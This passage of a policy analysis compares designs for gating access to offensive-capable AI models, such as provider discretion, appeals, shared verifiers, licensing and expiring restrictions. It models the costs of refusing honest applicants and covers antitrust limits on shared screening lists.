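| Opioid distributors | Few large suppliers | Modest fines, then very large ones years later | Lax despite concentration |
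| Gene synthesis | Fairly easily, but few had reason to | Reputation and government attention | A common standard lasted |
| Gated AI models | With difficulty, since the rival must approve them | Possible government order, and traceable misuse | Mostly stricter so far |

The market for gated AI models differs from the markets with the worst results because customers can't easily switch providers and sellers can suffer quickly. Either condition could change. A mutual recognition scheme, in which each provider accepts the other's approval, would help honest firms but would also make switching easier. A long period without a serious incident, or a government less willing to intervene, would lower L.

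### Data that would settle the question

The Chilean study is a useful template because it compared the same stations before and after a competitor arrived. An equivalent study of AI providers would need monthly counts of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, starting well before any rival launched a similar tier. The Chilean stations became more lenient at least two quarters before the competitor arrived, so data that begins on the launch date would miss part of the effect.

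If a provider normally approves 70% of applicants, a standard test would need about 1,250 applications before the change and 1,250 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. OpenAI planned in April for thousands of verified individuals, so at least the lower tiers probably have enough applications.

A higher approval rate could also mean that better applicants are applying. To rule that out, an auditor could give the provider's reviewers the same anonymised past applications every quarter, mixed in with new ones. If reviewers approve more of the past applications after a rival relaxes its rules, the standard has fallen. This method doesn't require data on misuse, which is too rare to measure quickly.

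Three other figures would fill in the model:

- The share of applicants refused by one provider whom the other approves, and the share of customers who move after a refusal. Together they would show how easily customers switch.
- Confirmed misuse per 1,000 members, with newly admitted groups counted separately. An average over all members would hide the higher risk that Currie and colleagues found among additional prescriptions.
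- What each incident cost the provider, in refunds, legal claims, lost contracts and days off the market. That would give a rough value for L.

Neither provider has published these figures. Each may fear that a rival would use them to win customers, or that its refusal rate would seem careless if low and unfair if high. A regulator could collect the figures from both companies and publish only combined results, late enough that neither could use them to match the other's standards.

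## Choosing between designs of a gate

A gate makes two kinds of mistake, refusing honest users and admitting malicious ones, and most ways of reducing one kind increase the other. A provider or legislator has six main designs to choose from:

- provider discretion
- published criteria with deadlines, reasons and an appeal
- a shared verifier whose credential works with every provider
- a government licence
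- access only through supervised products
- a gate that expires unless someone renews it

Gate designs differ in who makes the mistakes, who can correct them and how soon outsiders notice them. A programme can combine several designs, as Anthropic's already does.

### What strictness costs

Suppose 10,000 people and firms apply for access, and 100 of them are malicious. A lax gate admits 95% of the honest applicants and 40% of the malicious ones. A strict gate admits 70% and 5%.

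| Gate | Honest admitted | Honest refused | Malicious admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 9,405 | 495 | 40 |
| Strict | 6,930 | 2,970 | 5 |

The strict gate refuses 2,475 more honest users to stop 35 more malicious ones. It is the better choice only if the harm ratio, meaning the harm one admitted attacker does divided by the harm of refusing one honest user, is more than about 71.

The threshold doubles to about 141 if half the refused attackers would do equal harm with an open-weight model, because the strict gate then prevents the harm of only 17.5 attackers. The same arithmetic covers the extremes of admitting everyone and admitting nobody:

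| Least harmful choice | Harm ratio, if refused attackers do no harm | Harm ratio, if half do equal harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | Below 8 | Below 17 |
| Lax gate | 8 to 71 | 17 to 141 |
| Strict gate | 71 to 1,386 | 141 to 2,772 |
| Admit nobody | Above 1,386 | Above 2,772 |

In the earlier example, a new testing firm that had to use an open-weight model for a year spent about $9,000 more than an approved rival. If that is the typical cost of a refusal, then by the ratio above, the strict gate is worthwhile when an admitted attacker does more than about $640,000 of damage on average. The threshold rises to $1.3 million if half the refused attackers switch to an open model. A successful ransom attack on a hospital could easily cost more than that, but many attackers would fail or do less damage.

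Honest users can switch too. If r is the share of refused attackers who do equal harm elsewhere, and u is the share of refused honest users who lose nothing because they find an equal substitute, then

threshold = 2,475 × (1 − u) ÷ [35 × (1 − r)]

With r and u both at 0.5, the threshold returns to 71. An open-weight model weakens the case for strictness only if attackers switch to it more readily than honest users do. They may well do so, because a bank's lawyers can forbid it to use a Chinese model and criminals face no such constraint.

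### When the refusals fall on small users

The strict gate's 70% approval rate is an average across all honest applicants. Suppose 6,600 of them are individuals or small firms and 3,300 are large organisations, and 2,200 of the 2,475 extra refusals go to individuals or small firms. If the lax gate refuses 5% of each group, the strict gate admits 87% of the large organisations and 62% of the individuals and small firms.

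The threshold then depends on how much refusing a small user matters compared with refusing a large one. It stays at 71 if every refusal counts the same. If refusal harms a small firm three times as much as a large one, perhaps because the small firm can't afford an alternative, the threshold rises to about 196. If refusing a small firm counts half as much, because fewer people depend on its work, the threshold falls to 39. These figures exclude the cost to clients who have fewer firms bidding for their work.

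A provider can also set strictness separately for each group. Suppose 25 of the 35 extra attackers had posed as small users and 10 as large organisations. Being strict with small users then causes 88 honest refusals per attacker stopped, compared with about 28 for large organisations. At a harm ratio of 50, the provider should be strict with the organisations and lax with the small users, which is roughly the opposite of asking a small testing firm for four proofs and an established one for one. If all 35 had posed as small users, being strict with that group would cause about 63 honest refusals per attacker stopped, and being strict with organisations would stop nobody. The provider should then be lax with both groups at a harm ratio of 50, and strict with small users only at a ratio above 63. Before deciding, it should therefore check which kinds of account it has had to ban.

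### Provider discretion

Under pure discretion, the provider admits those it trusts without having to explain its choices. Anthropic started Project Glasswing this way in April 2026. This is the fastest design to start, which matters when defenders need a model before anyone has worked out sensible criteria. Keeping the criteria secret also makes it harder for impostors to know which documents to forge.

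A reviewer without written criteria tends to rely on reputation, which favours large companies and existing customers. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer's decisions reflect caution or favouritism, and the provider's own managers may not be able to either.

The failure would show in approvals that cluster among the provider's existing customers, and in similar applicants getting different answers. OpenAI, for example, admitted one member of a security team and refused a colleague. A provider can measure this inconsistency by having two reviewers judge the same files independently. If they disagree on 20 files in 100, the outcome of many applications depends on chance.

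### Published criteria, deadlines, reasons and appeal

Published criteria tell applicants what evidence to provide and let an auditor check a refusal against a rule. Deadlines prevent a provider from refusing people by never answering. Anthropic publishes criteria for its tiers and target response times for the lower two, but the only recourse for someone it refuses is to reapply to Anthropic.

Allowing appeals could improve the strict gate considerably. Suppose 60% of the people it refuses appeal, and a second reviewer with better evidence reinstates 80% of the honest ones and 5% of the malicious ones. This would admit about 1,430 more honest users and three more malicious ones, which is worthwhile unless the harm ratio exceeds about 500. With appeals, the strict gate admits 84% of honest applicants and 8% of malicious ones, and the harm ratio above which it is preferable to the lax gate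 falls from 71 to 33. The second reviewer would handle about 1,840 appeals, or roughly one person's working year at an hour each.

A provider that sets a deadline for deciding on applications also needs a rule for what happens when it misses the deadline. Approving applicants automatically would be reckless for an offensive tier, but refusing them automatically would defeat the purpose of the deadline. Anthropic's sensible compromise is to give qualified applicants Defense Access while they wait for a Red Team decision.

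When a provider refuses an applicant, it can give a short reason, such as "we could not read your document" or "the certificate is not in your firm's name". An honest applicant then knows what to fix, and an attacker learns very little. If the provider refuses someone because it suspects misuse, it can withhold the details.

The criteria for access also affect who applies. A 2025 proposal for differential access suggested judging defenders on how securely they can use a capability and how much others depend on them. It also described a scheme that would let many independent security researchers generate exploits under monitoring. The current programmes are narrower, because neither company normally gives individuals access to its offensive tier.

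Published criteria fail when applicants learn to satisfy them without being trustworthy, in which case misuse would concentrate among members admitted on one kind of proof. They also fail when a provider meets its deadlines by refusing doubtful cases, in which case refusals would bunch just before the deadline. A very high success rate on appeal points to careless first reviews, and a rate near zero suggests that appeals aren't getting a real second review.

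### A shared verifier

An applicant to both Anthropic and OpenAI currently has to prove the same facts twice. A shared verifier would check them once and issue a credential that every provider accepts. This would save the most money for small firms, whose fixed costs are highest relative to their size, and would also make changing providers easier.

The verifier can decide who is trustworthy for every provider, or each provider can decide for itself. Suppose there are two strict providers and everyone applies to both. If the providers decide separately and their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of honest applicants, or 891, end up with no provider, and about 10 attackers get in somewhere. If one verifier decides for both, 2,970 honest applicants have no provider and five attackers get in. The single decision locks out 2,079 more honest users to stop about five attackers, so it is worthwhile only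 at a harm ratio above roughly 440.

In the other version, providers share the evidence and decide separately. *xChk* (2026) proposes a credential that records which checks a person has passed, and each service decides which are enough. An ordinary login does not show whether a user merely has a company account or has shown a government ID and passed a live face check. This version still reduces paperwork, and a user refused by one provider can be accepted by another.

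Either version concentrates risk. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?*, which covers a bill that would require identity checks for ordinary chatbots, quotes critic Patrick Bos's warning that stored documents become "honeypots" for hackers. A verifier could reduce this risk by deleting each document after checking it and keeping only a record of the check.

A shared verifier can leave the same people stuck at every provider at once. Anthropic and OpenAI can look for this problem now, because both use Persona. If applicants who fail Persona's check at one company nearly always fail it at the other, the market already has the problem without the benefit of a portable credential.

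### A government licence

A public agency can check criminal records and intelligence that a company never sees, and courts can review its decisions. A licence requirement also applies to every provider, so no provider is tempted to win customers with easier checks.

The earlier cases show that a licensing agency can be too slow with individual applicants and too abrupt with whole countries. The DEA took 14 years to act on a judge's finding about research cannabis, and in June 2026 a US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in a single day. Signs that licensing is failing include queues that grow while the rules stay the same, approvals that favour domestic firms, and criteria that stay in force after anyone can download an equivalent model.

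As of early December 2026, no US bill or official standard appears to have set terms for verified access. The closest texts regulate developers or their models. President Trump's June executive order set up a voluntary framework in which developers and officials jointly "select trusted partners" for early access. According to Mondaq, the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In August, PYMNTS reported that officials had finished their protocols for testing models' cyber capabilities but had not disclosed the benchmarks.

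The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit their compliance with their own safety frameworks (Cybersecurity Dive). The auditors would check the developer, not its customers, though legislators could also require them to review a sample of decisions on applicants. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models.

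A more ambitious proposal comes from Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. It would sort AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2, Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks as capability rises | Open or gated |
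| 3, Frontier | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations and purposes | Not downloadable by the public |

Assessors would score a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. Its tier would be the highest that any score indicates. Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign tiers. Developers could do it quickly but without independent verification, and statutory thresholds would be authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, with an international standards body publishing the criteria and the evidence each tier requires, as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols.

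Having someone other than the seller write the rules would address the concern that Anthropic judges its own competitors. But the highest-score rule, read literally, would put a general model that writes excellent exploits in Tier 3 even when the user is an accountant, unless the assessors treated the filtered version as a separate system. Tier 3 also has no obvious place for a lone researcher. The ban on downloadable frontier weights would work only if other countries joined, since the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese.

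Toh and Jain require access for auditors and red-teamers in both upper tiers, which neither company's programme guarantees. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a matrix for weighing the security risks of such access.

### Supervised products

The provider or an approved partner can keep control of the model and sell only its results, so customers don't have to apply for access and attackers have few ways to steer the model. For the most dangerous capabilities, the 2025 researchers described an extreme form in which a government or other operator runs the model itself and tests other organisations' defences as a service. The US government is taking a similar approach to software flaws. According to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*, the government's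 Gold Eagle clearinghouse will use restricted models, including Mythos, to find vulnerabilities and will review the findings before disclosure.

Supervised products shift the earlier calculation in favour of strict gates. If such a product fully met the needs of 60% of the extra honest users that the strict gate refuses, only 990 would still be unserved, and the threshold would fall from 71 to about 28. This assumes that the product doesn't help attackers, which requires the seller to check that customers own the code they submit.

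If the provider offered the capability only through its own product, the design would fail the bug hunters, researchers and small testing firms that need direct access. Signs of this failure would include independent testers losing clients to the product, or its price staying below what rivals pay for the same tokens. A growing backlog of unpatched findings would be another sign, because users aren't protected until the flaws are fixed.

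### A gate that expires

Most restrictions last until someone decides to remove them, and verified users, who already have access, have no reason to ask for that. An expiring gate instead requires the provider to renew each restriction by a set date, with fresh evidence, or open the capability to ordinary customers.

The evidence should include an estimate of r, the share of refused attackers who could do the same harm elsewhere. If r rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while honest users have no substitute, the threshold for the strict gate rises from 141 to 707. A restriction that was right at launch can therefore become wrong even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Open-weight models have recently trailed by four to seven months, so six months is a reasonable first term for restricting a cyber capability. Biological capabilities may justify a longer term because the defences take longer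 to build.

Besanson comes close to proposing a gate with an expiry date, since one of the paper's three conditions for a presumptively legitimate gate is a published path to release with periodic review. But Besanson sets no review interval and no penalty for skipping a review, both of which an expiry date would supply.

The other duties in Besanson's framework would support a gate of any design. Regulated providers would publish response times, error rates and usage limits, so that an auditor could send identical requests through the provider's own product and its API and compare the results. They would have to offer similar customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and could not punish customers for also using a rival. Ordinary antitrust cases are too slow to replace these duties. Besanson estimates that they take five to ten years, by which time today's Mythos would be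 out of use.

An expiring gate may last too long if renewal becomes a formality, and identical justifications term after term would be a sign of this. It may also end too soon, while the danger is still high, if a provider misses a renewal date, so a short emergency extension with published reasons is a sensible precaution. A provider could also restart the term by renaming its model, so the term should attach to the capability, such as writing working browser exploits, rather than to the product name.

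### Combining the designs

The right mix of designs changes with a capability's age. Discretion suits the first few weeks, provided it has an end date. After that, published criteria with an appeal should be the main route, since the appeal restores access to many honest users while admitting few attackers. A supervised product should be available from early on for people who only need their own systems checked. A shared credential is worth adding if it carries evidence and leaves the decision to each provider. Government review should be limited to capabilities with very high harm ratios, such as attacks on power grids, and every restriction should expire.

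### Sharing criteria without breaking competition law

Providers can lawfully use the same criteria if each adopts them independently. Publishing the criteria makes this easy, because a company can copy a rival's rule without speaking to anyone. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements to apply the same rule or to refuse the same applicants.

American companies have had little official guidance on which collaborations with competitors might draw an antitrust challenge. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on such collaborations, which had defined "safety zones" for conduct unlikely to be challenged (DLA Piper, 2026). The agencies took comments on possible new guidance until April 2026 but do not appear to have issued final guidance by early December.

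Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes already leave room for joint safety work. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted agency guidance. One warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

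Another expert in that group pointed to *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. A court might likewise refuse to weigh safety against lost competition in AI. Providers with a common standard should therefore be ready to show how it helps competition, for example by letting more small firms qualify at more providers with a single set of documents. They would have a better case if applicants and independent experts helped write the standard, and if any provider were free to depart from it.

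Sharing a list of customers is more sensitive than sharing a list of criteria, but it is not automatically illegal. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed competitors to exchange information about customers who abused their contracts or paid late, because the companies had not agreed on how to treat those customers. AI companies already exchange information about some users through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect people who extract a model's outputs in breach of its terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a 2025 agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

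A lawful shared list would probably need to meet four conditions:

- It records what happened and when, with no recommendation to refuse.
- Each provider makes its own decision and keeps evidence that it did.
- The list contains nothing about prices, sales, waiting times or product plans.
- An independent body runs it, so that the companies' sales staff never see it.

### Business review letters

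Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) explains that the Justice Department issued more than 150 business review letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme lapse. Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, announced its return on 8 July 2026.

A company that wants a letter describes conduct it has not yet begun and supplies "all relevant data" and anything else the department requests. The department may reply that it has no present intention to challenge the plan, decline to answer, or take another position. The process used to take three to six months, and staff shortages may now make it slower.

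Open-weight models take about that long to catch up. A request about one model could be out of date when the answer arrives, so providers should ask about a procedure that would apply to every later model, such as the record format and rules of a shared list.

A favourable letter would not bind a court or a private plaintiff, and the department can change its position if the facts change. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that consumers are already suing several AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. A letter on shared screening would not stop a similar suit, though a plan the department had examined would probably be easier to defend. The letter would not protect the companies in Europe either.

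### What a shared list does to someone wrongly refused

In the worked example, the strict gate refuses 2,970 honest applicants and 95 malicious ones, so 97% of the applicants on a list of its refusals would be honest. A second provider that treated the list as a warning would mostly turn away people who had done nothing wrong, many of them small users with blurred documents or the wrong kind of certificate. They could not correct the mistake by applying elsewhere, and might never learn why they kept being refused.

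Providers should share only confirmed misuse, not ordinary refusals. They will still make mistakes, since a criminal may have taken over an honest customer's account. US credit-reporting law offers a model for correcting them. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell that person and name the agency that supplied it, and the person can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. A shared list of AI misuse should give customers the same rights and delete entries after a fixed period. Its operator must also send each correction to every provider that received the original entry, or the error will remain in their records after a successful appeal.

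### What a programme should publish

Outsiders can see very few of the failures described above. A provider could reveal most of them by publishing a few figures every quarter, with a one-quarter delay, and grouping countries with fewer than ten applicants so that nobody can identify individual applicants.

| Figure | Broken down by | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, including unfinished ones | Tier, applicant size, country | Whether some groups give up or never apply |
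| Approvals | Tier, applicant size, country, and whether the applicant competes with the provider | Small users, countries or rivals that the gate shuts out |
| Decision times | Median and slowest tenth, by tier and applicant size | Refusal by delay |
| Appeals | Number, share that succeed, time taken | Careless first reviews, or appeals that change nothing |
| Detected misuse | Confirmed cases per 1,000 members, by tier and type of proof | Which checks work, and which only add cost |
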